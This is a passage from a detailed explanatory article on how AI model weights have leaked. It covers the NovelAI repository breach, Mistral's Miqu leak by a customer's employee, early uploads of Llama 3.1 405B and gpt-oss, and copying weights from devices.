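The license did have some deterrent effect. Even Presser warned that users who charged for access to LLaMA should not be surprised to hear from Meta's lawyers. Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca from LLaMA but held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta. Companies and universities had good reason to obey the license even when they could easily get the files, because they have money and reputations to lose.

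But the reply is only half convincing as an account of Meta's aims. If Meta had only wanted to prevent commercial use, it could have let anyone who accepted the license download the weights, without reviewing applicants case by case. It had also said it wanted to prevent misuse, and once the torrent was out, the license gave it no practical way to stop spammers and scammers, who don't ask for permission.

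Biderman was more worried about the effect on honest researchers. She told The Verge that if people ignored the terms on which companies shared their models, it would "make it harder for people to release things." Researchers who had no part in the leak would then have more trouble getting the weights they needed for their work.

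## NovelAI: a breach of a company's code and models

In a breach leak, an outsider breaks into the developer's systems, takes the weights and publishes them. In October 2022, an intruder took NovelAI's image model, along with code the company used to develop and run it. NovelAI had not shared the model with anyone, whereas Stability AI and Meta had chosen who received their files.

### The product

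NovelAI is a subscription website run by Anlatan, an American company formed in June 2021. It began as a writing tool that used a language model to continue stories customers had started. The company launched an image generator on October 3, 2022, according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism.

The generator specialized in anime and was immediately popular, especially in Japan. By October 13, users of the Japanese art site Pixiv had posted 2,111 works tagged with NovelAI's name. Anlatan had made the generator by further training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures from Danbooru, a large anime image site. Stable Diffusion's license allowed commercial use, so Anlatan could keep the resulting weights on its own servers and charge users to generate images.

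Anlatan did not have to pay for the most expensive part of the training, which had produced Stable Diffusion. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, said in a question session that October that training Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on A100 cards at about $4 an hour, or roughly $600,000. A programmer published the transcript as imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. Anyone could get the trained model for free. NovelAI's customers were paying for a convenient website and for the further training, and the results of that training were all in the weights.

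### The break-in

On October 6, three days after the launch, NovelAI announced on Twitter that someone had broken into Anlatan's repository on GitHub, a site that hosts private as well as public code. NovelAI said that some of its software and source code had leaked, according to novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), a page in a Chinese users' guide that seems unconnected to the company.

One Japanese report dated the leak to October 8, but the company announced it on October 6. That is therefore the better date for the breach, and October 8 may be when the files began to spread widely.

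The same Japanese report noted in December 2022 that nobody had explained how the intruder got in, and the method remains unknown. Intruders commonly get into private repositories through a stolen password, an access key left in code or an employee's infected computer, but there is no good reason to favor any one of these explanations here.

It is also unclear whether the intruder reached any customer data. NovelAI announced a loss of software and code, not of customer records. Anlatan had said that it did not store customers' generated pictures on its servers, which would have limited what the intruder could take. If the published files had included names or email addresses, some of the many people who went through them would probably have noticed. But the intruder could still have seen customer records and not published them.

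Even an explicit denial can leave doubt about what was exposed. Suno, which sells AI-generated music, also confirmed a break-in but said it had exposed no sensitive personal information. According to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, however, the hacker reportedly had information on hundreds of thousands of customers, including email addresses and phone numbers. Suno may simply not count an email address as sensitive.

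### What the leak contained

NovelAI's announcement, as novelai.dev summarized it, did not mention models. Anlatan was more specific in the takedown notices it sent later that autumn. Anlatan (2022) complained to GitHub that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. It added that the user had copied "hydra", its backend infrastructure (the software that runs on its servers). The original was in a private repository that the user had no permission to access.

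This is good evidence that the leaked files were genuine. Anlatan swore under penalty of perjury that its notice was accurate, and it had no reason to claim someone else's files as its own.

The files spread by torrent, apparently in two parts. An anonymous guide, *NovelAI Tutorial*, gives the source of the main checkpoint as "novelaileak or novelaileakpt2". It also mentions a configuration file, a separate file for the part of the model that turns compressed numbers into a picture, and a folder of small add-on modules.

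A user called LibreSD, in *NovelAI*, later put converted copies of the checkpoints on Hugging Face. Their names and sizes show that the intruder got more than the finished product:

| File | Size | Probable contents |
|---|---|---|
| animefull-final-pruned | 4.27 GB | Finished model, trained on all the pictures |
| animefull-latest | 7.7 GB | Latest checkpoint from training |
| animefull-prevgood | 7.7 GB | Earlier checkpoint, kept as a fallback |
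| animesfw-final-pruned | 2.13 GB | Finished model, trained without explicit pictures |

The contents in the last column are guesses from the file names ("sfw" stands for "safe for work"), but the file sizes support them. A 4.27 GB file at 4 bytes per parameter holds about 1.07 billion parameters, as does a 2.13 GB file at 2 bytes per parameter. The two finished models therefore probably have the same number of parameters, with one stored at 32 bits per parameter and the other at 16.

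The 7.7 GB files are 3.43 GB larger than the finished model. At 4 bytes per parameter, the difference is enough for another 860 million parameters, the size of the network in Stable Diffusion that removes noise to form an image. During training, developers often keep a second copy of this network that holds averages of its recent values, and they remove that copy from the finished file because it isn't needed to generate images. The intruder had most likely taken Anlatan's working files, which were a better starting point for further training than the finished model.

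These four files add up to about 22 GB, and LibreSD's collection also included a fifth checkpoint and the add-on modules. The whole leak must have been larger, since it also contained code. Downloading 22 GB takes about an hour at 50 megabits per second, and home computers could run the model. On October 10, novelai.dev reported that a popular free program for Stable Diffusion now worked on a graphics card with only 4 GB of memory.

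### What the code added to the weights

Someone with only the weights would have got worse pictures than NovelAI's customers did, because Anlatan had also changed how the model processed their requests. Stable Diffusion passes the user's text through the layers of a component called CLIP and uses the output of the last layer. NovelAI used the output of the layer before it. The company explained in a blog post that the values change abruptly in the last layer and that the earlier ones might guide the model better.

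A user who ran NovelAI's weights with the standard setting would give the model numbers unlike those it was trained on. Anyone with the leaked code could see what to change. The anonymous guide mentions a patch that early users had applied to their software, apparently to make this change, and says readers no longer need it.

NovelAI published that blog post days after the breach. Mostaque said it also covered prompts three times as long as usual and pictures in shapes other than the standard square. He said NovelAI had been about to publish its improvements, perhaps the following week. If so, the leak revealed little about its methods that it had meant to keep secret. But the post described techniques, and there is no sign that the company had planned to give away the weights.

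### Why everything went at once

A server that hosts a model has to load the weights each time it starts, so its code or settings must record where the weights are and how to get them. Engineers who improve the model need the training code and the checkpoints. It is convenient to give the same accounts access to the weights, the server code and the training code, but then an intruder who gets into one of those accounts can reach all three.

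The checkpoints were probably not in the GitHub repository itself, because GitHub rejects ordinary files larger than about 100 MB and the largest checkpoints were 77 times that size. The intruder plausibly got into GitHub, found the address and a working key for the storage that held the weights, and used them to download the weights. Anlatan has not confirmed this, and the intruder may have had separate access to the storage.

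The usual advice is meant to break this chain. *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026), by the American law firm Venable, recommends keeping passwords and access keys out of code and making any necessary keys short-lived. It also cites GitHub's advice to give each account only the access it needs and to replace exposed keys immediately. An intruder who copied a repository would then find no key in it, or one that had expired. But someone who took over the account of an engineer with access to both code and weights could still take both.

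A breach of GitHub itself in May 2026 shows how much attackers can access through a single account. Attackers got a GitHub employee to install a malicious code editor extension, which collected the access keys stored on that computer. They used the keys to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's private repositories, including source code, deployment scripts and internal settings, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*. GitHub replaced its critical keys the day it detected the breach, but the attackers already had the files and offered them for sale.

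### The dispute over copied code

Many people ran Stable Diffusion through Automatic1111, a free program known by its developer's username. Within days of the NovelAI leak, the developer added support for hypernetworks. These small extra networks adjust the main model's internal values as it runs, for example to push its pictures toward a certain style. The add-on modules in the leak were hypernetworks, so users could load them along with the leaked model.

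Mostaque accused the developer of using stolen code. According to novelai.dev, moderators of the Stable Diffusion community on Discord asked him to remove the feature because NovelAI's core developers were sure it was connected to the leaked source. He refused, and they banned him.

Mostaque took responsibility for the ban. He said that Stability AI had a strict policy of not supporting stolen code, for safety and legal liability reasons, and would not support leaked models either. He openly acknowledged the August leak of Stability AI's own weights, which happened after the company gave them to academics. He also denied that Stability AI had a commercial partnership with NovelAI, though engineers at the two companies had helped each other.

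AUTOMATIC1111 replied that he had written the code himself, based on old, publicly available research. The function in question had been public since December 21, 2021, more than nine months before the breach. He also argued that hypernetworks were not unique to NovelAI. novelai.dev took this account from an anonymous summary, so it may not reflect his argument exactly.

His defense is a plausible explanation for any shared lines that appear in the old public function. NovelAI had built on public code too, so both programmers could have copied them from there. If his program also shared lines found only in NovelAI's private code, he would need another explanation. A comparison of all three sets of code could settle this, but Mostaque did not offer one in his answer. He said he had relied partly on messages that were not public.

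NovelAI's developers were right that the feature had some connection with the leak, since it appeared just after the leak and could load the leaked files. This doesn't prove copying, because a programmer can often work out how to load a file by examining it. On October 11, the program also added a setting that shifts the random numbers used to make a picture. novelai.dev reported that setting it to 31337 gave results close to those of NovelAI's official service. Somebody must have found that number in the leaked code or by trial and error, but using a number is much less than copying a program.

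The charge of copying therefore remains unproven. Mostaque's objection that the program helped people use a stolen model was stronger, and AUTOMATIC1111 does not seem to have disputed it. Whether that deserved a ban depends on what one expects of developers of general-purpose tools. The feature was also useful to people who had nothing to do with the leak, and by October 11 they could use it to train their own hypernetworks.

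The developer also accused NovelAI of copying from him, and the evidence for this accusation is better. Mostaque said NovelAI had admitted that its code included some copied AGPL code, removed it as soon as someone pointed it out, and apologized. NovelAI's server code was private, so people most likely discovered the copying because of the leak. Mostaque contrasted this apology with AUTOMATIC1111's refusal to back down, but the comparison is fair only if AUTOMATIC1111 had copied something.

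Mostaque's account of the license is confusing. The AGPL is an open-source license that requires anyone who offers a modified program over a network to give its users the source code. Yet in the same answer he said that AUTOMATIC1111's program was not open source and was probably under copyright. If the copied code came from that program, the two statements can't both be right. The program's users were still asking questions about its license in November.

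The ban had little practical effect. Stability AI did not try to have the program removed from GitHub, and Mostaque invited the developer to appeal. On October 13, the program disappeared from the pinned guide on Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum, but many people were still using it when SDXL came out.

### NovelAI publishes the model itself

Almost two years after the breach, NovelAI released one of these models, "NovelAI Diffusion Anime V1 (Full)", on Hugging Face for research and personal use. The company described it there as its oldest anime model, without mentioning the leak.

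The release almost certainly dates from August 20, 2024. A NovelAI account added the license to *nai-anime-v1-full* on August 20, and a user was suggesting corrections to the model's description by September 11, 2024 (TheFresh, 2024, *Update README.md*).

The released model is probably the one that leaked as "animefull". Both names refer to a model trained on the full set of pictures, and NovelAI told users to apply the same change to CLIP. But the official package contained less than the leak, leaving out the add-on modules, the server code, and CLIP, which users could copy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its license barred commercial use, so a company still could not legally build a product on it.

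By then NovelAI had little reason to guard the file. It had replaced the model with better ones, and in 2026 it was still selling subscriptions to hosted image generators, as NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* shows. The release gave people a lawful way to get the old weights, but only long after others had built new models from the stolen checkpoint.

### A leak without recipients

NovelAI's leaked image model was the main asset of a product it had been selling for three days. Stability AI, by contrast, was about to give Stable Diffusion away, and Meta did not charge researchers for LLaMA. After the breach, people with a suitable graphics card could make similar pictures without a NovelAI subscription. Customers who had no such card, or did not want to set up the software, still had a reason to pay.

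NovelAI had also kept its weights to itself and sold only the generated images, a precaution that would have prevented the other two leaks. Hosting a model removes the risk that an approved researcher will pass it on, but it does not protect the weights from an outsider who can get into the developer's file storage.

Anlatan also had fewer leads. Meta and Stability AI could start from their lists of approved researchers, but Anlatan had no such list and had to look for traces of the intruder in its own systems.

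## Miqu: a customer's employee publishes a Mistral model

A developer that gives model files to business customers has to trust everyone at those companies who can access the files. In a partner leak, someone at a business partner publishes files the partner was allowed to hold, without having to break in as the intruder did at NovelAI. The partner is also a paying customer that the developer presumably wants to keep.

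In January 2024, a customer's employee published a model belonging to Mistral AI, a Paris company then less than a year old. The model was called miqu-1-70b, or Miqu for short.

### From upload to confirmation

The history of miqudev's Hugging Face page for *miqu-1-70b* begins on January 26, 2024. VentureBeat dates the upload to "on or about January 28", so miqudev probably created the page and then added the files over the next two days. An anonymous 4chan user, possibly miqudev, posted a link to the files on January 28.

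miqudev did not say who had made the model and attached no license. The brief description called Miqu the "first model in the potential series" and told users to format their questions as they would for Mistral's models. It also listed the settings miqudev had tested and warned users not to change the one that let the model handle texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

Users soon suspected that the model came from Mistral, and some thought the company had leaked it on purpose. Mistral had recently released Mixtral, its best downloadable model, by simply posting a torrent, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

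Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, gave a different explanation on X on January 31, in a post that TechBriefly reproduces. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and wrote that the leaked copy was quantized and watermarked. He described it as an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had released for download in July 2023, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The main training finished on September 27, 2023, four months before the leak and the same day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

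Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". The company had never offered it to the public, so he probably meant that several customers had received it without strict precautions. But Mistral had evidently not authorized the publication, since he called it a leak.

### Why Mistral gave customers the files

Mistral had planned from the start to let customers have its weights. Smith and Lewin (2023), in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, published *mistral.ai strategic memo*, which had helped the company raise money before it had a product. In the memo, the founders promised that the weights would "always be accessible to our customers." They planned to publish some models for everyone and reserve the strongest for customers who negotiated access.

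Mistral's founders argued that hosted access forced businesses to send valuable company data and sensitive user data to someone else's servers, sometimes under another country's laws. A customer with the weights could run the model on its own machines and keep its data there. Its engineers could also connect the model more closely to their other software, instead of only sending it text and reading the answers. OpenAI offered only hosted access, so handing over the weights gave Mistral, a small newcomer, something different to sell.

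Mistral also had a practical reason to send customers the model files. In Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), published the day Miqu's training finished, the company said it was still working on hosted services. It opened the first to the public as a beta test 75 days later, on December 11, according to Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023). Mistral could have run private servers for individual customers in the meantime, but sending them files was easier and let them start at once.

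In return, Mistral gave up the ability to see how customers used the model or to switch off a copy. It could choose its customers carefully, since it had only four in September 2023, according to Smith (2023), in *‘The economics of trading equity for compute are not great’*. But each customer decided which of its own employees could reach the files. Suppose that four companies each gave access to 25 people, and that each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model. The chance of a leak would be:

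1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 10%

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a few customers can mean many people with access to the weights. Mistral could hold a customer to its contract, which Stability AI and Meta could not do with strangers who had downloaded a torrent. But the contract could not retrieve the leaked files, the largest of which fits on a cheap USB stick.

Mistral's founders had good reason to know the risk. Two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had led work on LLaMA at Meta, and the model leaked less than four months before Smith and Lewin published the memo. The founders listed their LLaMA work among their credentials but did not discuss what would happen if a customer leaked a Mistral model.

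### What a quantized copy was worth

miqudev uploaded three quantized versions of the model and no full-precision copy. The files were much smaller than the 140 GB that a model of this size takes up at 16 bits:

| Version | Size | Average bits per parameter | Share of the 16-bit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit | 48.8 GB | 5.6 | 35% |
| 4-bit | 41.4 GB | 4.7 | 30% |
| 2-bit | 25.5 GB | 2.9 | 18% |

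The averages are higher than the names suggest because the format stores some layers more precisely and adds a scale for each small group of weights. All three versions were in a format for llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Quantization helped the model spread because far more people could run a 41 GB file than a 140 GB one.

It also permanently reduced the precision of the weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but a 5-bit number only 32. The software rounds each weight to the nearest available value, and nobody can recover the original from the rounded one. The errors are usually small at 5 bits and much more noticeable at 2.

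Rounding is a bigger problem for people who want to train the model further. Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, most of them much smaller than the gap between two of the 32 values, so rounding would erase the changes. People usually convert the weights back to 16 bits first, which makes room for small changes, although training still starts from the rounded values.

152334H (2024) set up the *miqu-1-70b-sf* page for such a conversion on January 30, a day before Mensch confirmed the leak. VentureBeat reported that Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, called the result "a good unquantized version". His description is right about the format but could mislead, because the conversion restored the file's full size without recovering any of the lost precision.

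152334H gave the converted model and the 5-bit original the same request, for florid prose about a "cute catgirl". The two outputs began with the same 22 words and then differed. 152334H said they matched "roughly (but not entirely)". A language model chooses each word partly based on the words before it, so a tiny difference in the arithmetic can change one word and, as a result, the rest of the text. The test suggests that the conversion worked, but it can't show how much quality Mistral's original had lost before the conversion.

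Other people could now build on the model with standard tools. In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram stacked overlapping blocks of the converted model's 80 layers into a 120-layer model with 103 billion parameters. Publishing only a quantized copy had delayed such work by a few days at most.

Mensch did not say whether Mistral or the employee had quantized the model. If Mistral gave its customers only quantized files, it withheld the full-precision weights, an easy precaution that reduced quality only slightly. If the customer had the full-precision weights, the employee may have quantized them so that more people could use the model.

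### How Miqu compared with Mistral's products

When Miqu leaked, Mistral sold hosted access to three chat models. People could also download two of them, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. The third, Mistral Medium, was available to the public only on Mistral's servers. It was the best of the three, scoring 8.6 on MT-Bench, a test in which another AI model grades answers out of 10. Mixtral scored 8.3 and Mistral 7B 7.6.

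Miqu was roughly as good as Mistral Medium. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, 152334H's converted copy of Miqu scored 75.5% on a public leaderboard. The Decoder had reported about 75% for Mistral Medium. When 152334H ran the same test, Miqu scored 74.0%, so a difference of about a point means little.

Other early results were less consistent. A user called N8 Programs ran the 4-bit version on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges people's emotions, and it scored 83.5, higher than Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4. But TechBriefly also described a test based on German data protection exams, in which Miqu got 17 of 18 questions right and ignored an instruction to answer "OK". Mixtral made no mistakes in that test. Eighteen questions are too few to rank two models, and The Decoder found that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral in most of the early comparisons.

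People whose computers had enough memory could now run a model at home that did about as well as the best one Mistral sold. Mensch never said whether Miqu was an early version of Mistral Medium. The similar scores are consistent with that, but they could also be the result of Mistral using similar data and methods for two separate models.

### Credit instead of removal

Mensch also opened a pull request on Miqu's Hugging Face page, titled "Might consider attribution". VentureBeat mistakenly called it a comment. The edit changed the model's description and left all three weight files in place. The page's later history includes the edit, so miqudev apparently accepted it.

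Mistral therefore asked publicly for credit, not removal. A user urged Hugging Face in *Ethical issue(s)* to take the model down, and others objected. The weight files were still on the page about a year later, so Mistral probably had not privately asked the site to remove them.

Mensch named neither the employee nor the customer, and nobody else has publicly identified them. Since he knew that the leaker worked for a customer, Mistral probably knew which one, perhaps from the watermark. Mensch had told Smith the name of one of the company's four clients the previous September, but nothing links that client to the leak. Miqudev may have been the employee or someone who got the files from the employee. The customer may have disciplined or dismissed the employee, and Mistral may have ended the contract, without either company announcing it.

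### Why Mistral was so mild

One explanation is that the model was already out of date. Mensch called it old and said that Mistral had "made good progress since." According to Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, the company released a stronger model, Mistral Large, on February 26, about four weeks after the leak. In that day's changelog, it labeled even Mistral Medium an "old model".

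Miqu probably didn't cost much to make, either. Mistral had planned to rent 1,536 Nvidia H100 cards from September. If it got them on time and used them all for Miqu from September 1 to 27, the training took just under a million card-hours. At the $2 to $2.50 an hour that Smith quotes, that would have cost about $2 million to $2.5 million. This excludes salaries and Meta's much larger investment in Llama 2, which Mistral did not have to pay for.

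Although Miqu was out of date, it competed with the best model Mistral sold until Mistral Large came out four weeks later. A company worried only about lost sales would therefore have had some reason to ask Hugging Face to take the files down, if only to make them harder for casual users to find.

The other explanation is that enforcement would not have been worthwhile for Mistral. By the time Mensch posted, others had downloaded and converted the weights, and in the debate that followed over removing them, one user promised to share them by torrent. A takedown would have removed the best-known page but not the other copies. Mistral's legal claim was also awkward, because the company had built Miqu on weights that Meta had trained.

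Mistral also had a reputation to protect. Its founders had told investors that publishing models would attract developers and help the company hire top researchers. Taking legal action against enthusiasts for sharing a Mistral model would have annoyed those people, and naming the customer might have put off other businesses. Asking for credit avoided both risks and drew attention to a Mistral model that was getting results close to GPT-4's. Later, wolfram credited Mistral with the original and urged readers to use the company's newer official models.

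The cost of enforcement is the better explanation because it accounts for both the request for credit and the lack of a takedown. The model's age made the decision easier, since Mistral had less to gain from enforcement. Mistral might have reacted very differently if the employee had leaked Mistral Large a month before its release.

Mistral kept giving customers its weights even after it had its own servers. In 2026 it still let businesses choose between using its hosted models and running them in their own environment. It had retired the hosted version of the first Mistral Medium in June 2025, but Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 1.0* still invited customers to ask for the weights. Mistral evidently thought the business it won this way was worth the risk of another leak.

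## Weights published early by mistake or shipped inside products

A developer can expose its weights even when everyone with access is loyal and nobody breaks in. Someone preparing a release may publish the files too soon, or the developer may install them on customers' phones and computers, where an owner can copy them.

Developers can easily publish a large model early by mistake because they upload it before they announce it. The files can take hours to upload, and the companies that will host the model or write software for it need time to prepare. A developer can keep the files on a private page until the announcement, but one wrong setting makes the page public early.

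### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024, but a torrent of its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, was circulating the day before. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, published on release day, reported that the model had allegedly leaked on Hugging Face and that people could download it through 4chan.

Chinese accounts give a later date because of the time difference. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) puts the news in the early morning of July 23, when it was still July 22 in the United States. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* cites a post on X from that night. The post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, gives 17:51 UTC on July 22, or 1:51 AM on July 23 in Beijing.

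The Hugging Face page soon disappeared. NewBeeNLP thought its owner had failed to make it private in time, but did not name the owner. The owner could have been someone at Meta, or someone at a company that had received the files early to prepare for the launch. GenAI360 put "accidentally" in quotation marks. Someone who uploaded the model on purpose and then changed their mind would have left the same evidence, so an accident is plausible but unproven.

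Test scores for the new models also got out early. Dataconomy's *Leaked* (2024) covered the scores, which had appeared on Reddit, and Wallstreetcn traced them to a GitHub page belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's staff were presumably preparing to offer the model to customers. The Microsoft connection supports only the scores, though some people took it as proof that the whole leak was real.

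### Why the reported sizes differ

Wallstreetcn and NewBeeNLP give the size of the download as about 763.84 GB, GenAI360 as almost 820 GB. Both figures are right. File-sharing programs often count in binary gigabytes (GiB) of 1,073,741,824 bytes but label them GB, while a decimal gigabyte is exactly one billion bytes:

763.84 GiB × 1.0737 ≈ 820 GB

That is still about 10 GB more than 405 billion parameters should take up at 2 bytes each. The official release had the same surplus. Soon after it came out, alielfilali01 asked in *405B or 410B ?* why Hugging Face counted 410 billion parameters in a model that Meta advertised as having 405 billion. Another user pointed to the key-value heads, the parts of each layer that store information about earlier words so the model can refer back to it. Meta's paper described 8 per layer, but the uploaded model had 16.

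The explanation holds up arithmetically. Each head has one set of weights for keys and another for values. A set has 128 × 16,384 weights, and the model has 126 layers, so eight extra heads per layer add:

2 × 8 × 128 × 16,384 × 126 ≈ 4.23 billion parameters

Meta later replaced these files with a version that had 8 heads per layer. Endor Labs' *meta-llama/Llama-3.1-405B* gives its exact parameter count as 405,853,388,800. Adding the extra heads to that count gives the size of the first official upload:

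| Files | Parameters | Decimal size | Binary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later official version, 8 heads per layer | 405.85 billion | 811.7 GB | 755.96 GiB |
| First official upload, 16 heads per layer | 410.08 billion | 820.2 GB | 763.84 GiB |
| Leaked download | not reported | about 820 GB | 763.84 GiB |

The leaked download's size matches that of the first official upload to the second decimal place. It was very probably real, because a forger working from Meta's advertised figure before the release would have made a file of about 810 GB. The download could hold only one of the two versions of the 405B that Meta released, since each takes up 820 GB. One version had only the basic training, and the other was further trained to follow instructions.

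### What one day was worth

Few people can have used the model much before its release. Wallstreetcn reported a download speed of "around 14M per second". If that means megabytes, the download took about 16 hours, and someone who started when the post on X appeared would have finished at about 6 AM New York time on release day. If it means megabits, the download took more than five days, and Meta's copy would have been available long before it finished.

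They then needed enough memory to run the model. Even at 5 bits per parameter, it takes up about 256 GB, more than ten times the memory of a top gaming card of the time. Companies and universities with enough data-center cards could run it, but they had little reason to risk a dispute with Meta over a model they could get legally the next day.

People who waited for the official 405B almost certainly got the same model as the leaked one, which was the same size, so early work on the leaked copy would have carried over. By contrast, people who had adapted SDXL 0.9 needed to start again with version 1.0.

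The leak bypassed Meta's approval page. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 requires users to share their contact details before downloading the files from the official page, and companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release must get separate permission. Torrent users did neither. But the license also lets anyone who has the model pass it on with a copy of the agreement, so after July 23 people could legally get it from others without giving Meta their details.

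Meta mainly lost control of the announcement. People outside the company compared the models before it could present them, and some of the comparisons were garbled. Wallstreetcn's article says that the 70-billion-parameter version cost three times as much to run as OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, but the automatic summary above the article attributes that cost to the 405-billion-parameter version.

Wallstreetcn also wondered whether Meta had leaked the model on purpose, as it believed the company had done with the first LLaMA. The first leak is weak evidence for this, since it came through a link Meta had sent to an approved applicant, and Meta then asked websites to remove the copies. A company about to publish a model also gains little by leaking it on 4chan first.

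### OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. They were its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Outsiders had found them on Hugging Face four days earlier.

*Leak suggests OpenAI's open-source AI model release is imminent* (Daws, 2025), which TAO Daily reposted, describes screenshots of pages named yofo-deepcurrent/gpt-oss-120b and yofo-wildflower/gpt-oss-20b. The accounts had OpenAI staff among their members, and the pages soon disappeared. An X user called main_horse posted about the larger model at 08:42 UTC on August 1, judging by the post's ID number.

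Both mention a leaked configuration file, a small text file that lists a model's dimensions so that software can arrange the weights. According to the leaked details, each of the larger model's 36 layers had 128 "experts", small networks of which the model uses only 4 for each token. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) later confirmed all three numbers. The model has 117 billion parameters in total and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token.

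The configuration file was therefore real, but it is much harder to tell whether the weights were also released. A Hacker News commenter reported that a screenshot showed the larger model taking up about 65 GB, which matches the official file size listed by SemiAnalysis, 60.8 GiB (65.3 GB). Configuration details alone would take up a few kilobytes, so the page probably held the complete weights.

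The public may not have been able to download the gpt-oss files. Hugging Face can show visitors the names and sizes of a model's files while blocking downloads, as it does on Meta's page for Llama 3.1 405B. If the files were open to everyone, a visitor with a one-gigabit connection would have needed about nine minutes to copy the larger model, and one with a typical home connection of 100 megabits almost an hour and a half. The reports do not say how long the pages were up.

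The discussion afterwards suggests that few people, if any, had a copy. In the Hacker News thread, reproduced on the site frontpage as "OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face", one commenter said the 20B model was dense, meaning it used all its parameters for every token. In fact, it has 32 experts per layer and uses 4 of them for each token. Anyone with the weights could have corrected this by opening the configuration file, but the correction in the thread quotes figures from the official release.

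OpenAI has publicly acknowledged only the loss of information. In a demonstration on release day, it told the larger model that "some details about you have leaked onto the internet" and asked it to find out how many experts it had. The model searched the web, looked at 27 more pages or results, and found the answer in an article about the leak. OpenAI probably would not have joked about the leak if it had done real damage.

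On this evidence, the gpt-oss case was an early exposure of technical details, not a confirmed weight leak. Llama 3.1 405B did leak, since people could download a complete model.

Ineptitude explains the release better than a publicity stunt does. Some Hacker News commenters suspected a stunt, and one wrote "accidentally on purpose", but another asked, "Why not mere ineptitude?" main_horse's post went up at 1:42 AM in San Francisco, an odd hour to seek attention, and the codenames in the account names look like an attempt to avoid it.

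OpenAI says it worked with 14 software and cloud platforms before the launch, including Hugging Face, Azure and llama.cpp. It also names four hardware companies and three early users. Some of these 21 organizations may not have received the weights, because a programmer can use random numbers in their place to check that software loads a new design and to measure how fast it runs. But checking that the answers are right requires the real weights, and each additional organization that receives them before the launch is another place where a wrong setting can expose them.

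### Replaced and withdrawn models

Copies also survive when a developer replaces or withdraws a model that it meant to publish. Meta's replacement of the Llama 3.1 files is a harmless example. On August 1, 2024, nine days after the release, ArthurZ, a Hugging Face employee who belonged to Meta's group on the site, proposed in *8-kv-heads* removing eight key-value heads from the 8-bit version of the 405B model. The extra heads were probably duplicates, since Meta could drop them so quickly without retraining. New users of the 16-bit version now download about 8.5 GB less. Anyone who got the model in July, from Meta or by torrent, still has the larger file unless they replaced it.

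Here the old copies do no harm beyond taking up disk space. If Meta had instead discovered that the model was dangerous, it could still only have stopped offering the file and asked people to delete their copies. The license lets Meta end a user's rights only if the user breaks the terms. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names an even more permissive license, Apache 2.0, which OpenAI cannot revoke from people who follow it, so they could legally keep using and sharing a withdrawn gpt-oss model.

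A copy that survives a withdrawal does not always remain a leak. Someone who copied a gpt-oss model on August 1, before its page was deleted, would have had a leaked file, but four days later the same file was free for anyone to use.

Because a release can't be undone, safety testing has to come before it. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, using biology and cybersecurity data to stop it from refusing requests, and measured how capable it became. Even the retrained versions stayed below the level OpenAI's safety policy classes as high capability. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI says the results informed its decision to publish. A mistaken upload does much less damage if such tests have already been done.

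### Weights on users' devices

Some developers deliberately put weights on users' devices as part of a product. Google, for example, installs small models called Gemini Nano on Android phones and in its Chrome browser. A model on the device can work without an internet connection and without sending the user's text to a server, and the developer doesn't have to pay to run it.

A developer that ships a model inside a phone app puts a copy of the weights on a device that someone else owns. If the app stores them as an ordinary file, the owner can unpack the app and copy it. Encryption prevents this simple kind of copying, but the app has to decrypt the weights before the phone can run the model at a useful speed. The app either contains the key or fetches it from a server. An owner with full control of the phone can look for the key, or let the app decrypt the weights and then copy them from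 memory.

Manufacturers can make this much harder. Many phones have a protected area that other software can't read, and an app could decrypt its model only there. But these areas tend to have little memory, and the chips that run models quickly are often outside them. A developer can also keep some of the model's layers on its own server, so the file on the phone is incomplete. The app then needs a connection for every answer, which defeats much of the purpose of putting the model on the phone.

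The person copying the weights can also choose which phone to take them from. The developer has to protect the file on every phone that runs the app, including old ones with known security flaws, because one successful copy is enough to supply everybody else.

Models small enough to run on a phone or laptop used to be too weak for the extraction of their weights to matter much. gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB of memory, yet OpenAI reported that it did about as well on common tests as o3-mini, a closed-weight model it had released earlier the same year. Microsoft brought a version to Windows computers on the day of the release. The weights of gpt-oss-20b are public, but a company that put a secret model of similar quality on the same computers could not count on keeping it secret.

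### Is extraction a leak?

The three conditions for a weight leak are awkward to apply here, because the developer chose to put the weights on the device. The developer still has some control over the installed copy, since it can replace the model in an update or stop the app from running it. It has no such control over a working copy that the device's owner has extracted. If the owner had no permission to extract it, all three conditions are met, even if nobody else receives the file.

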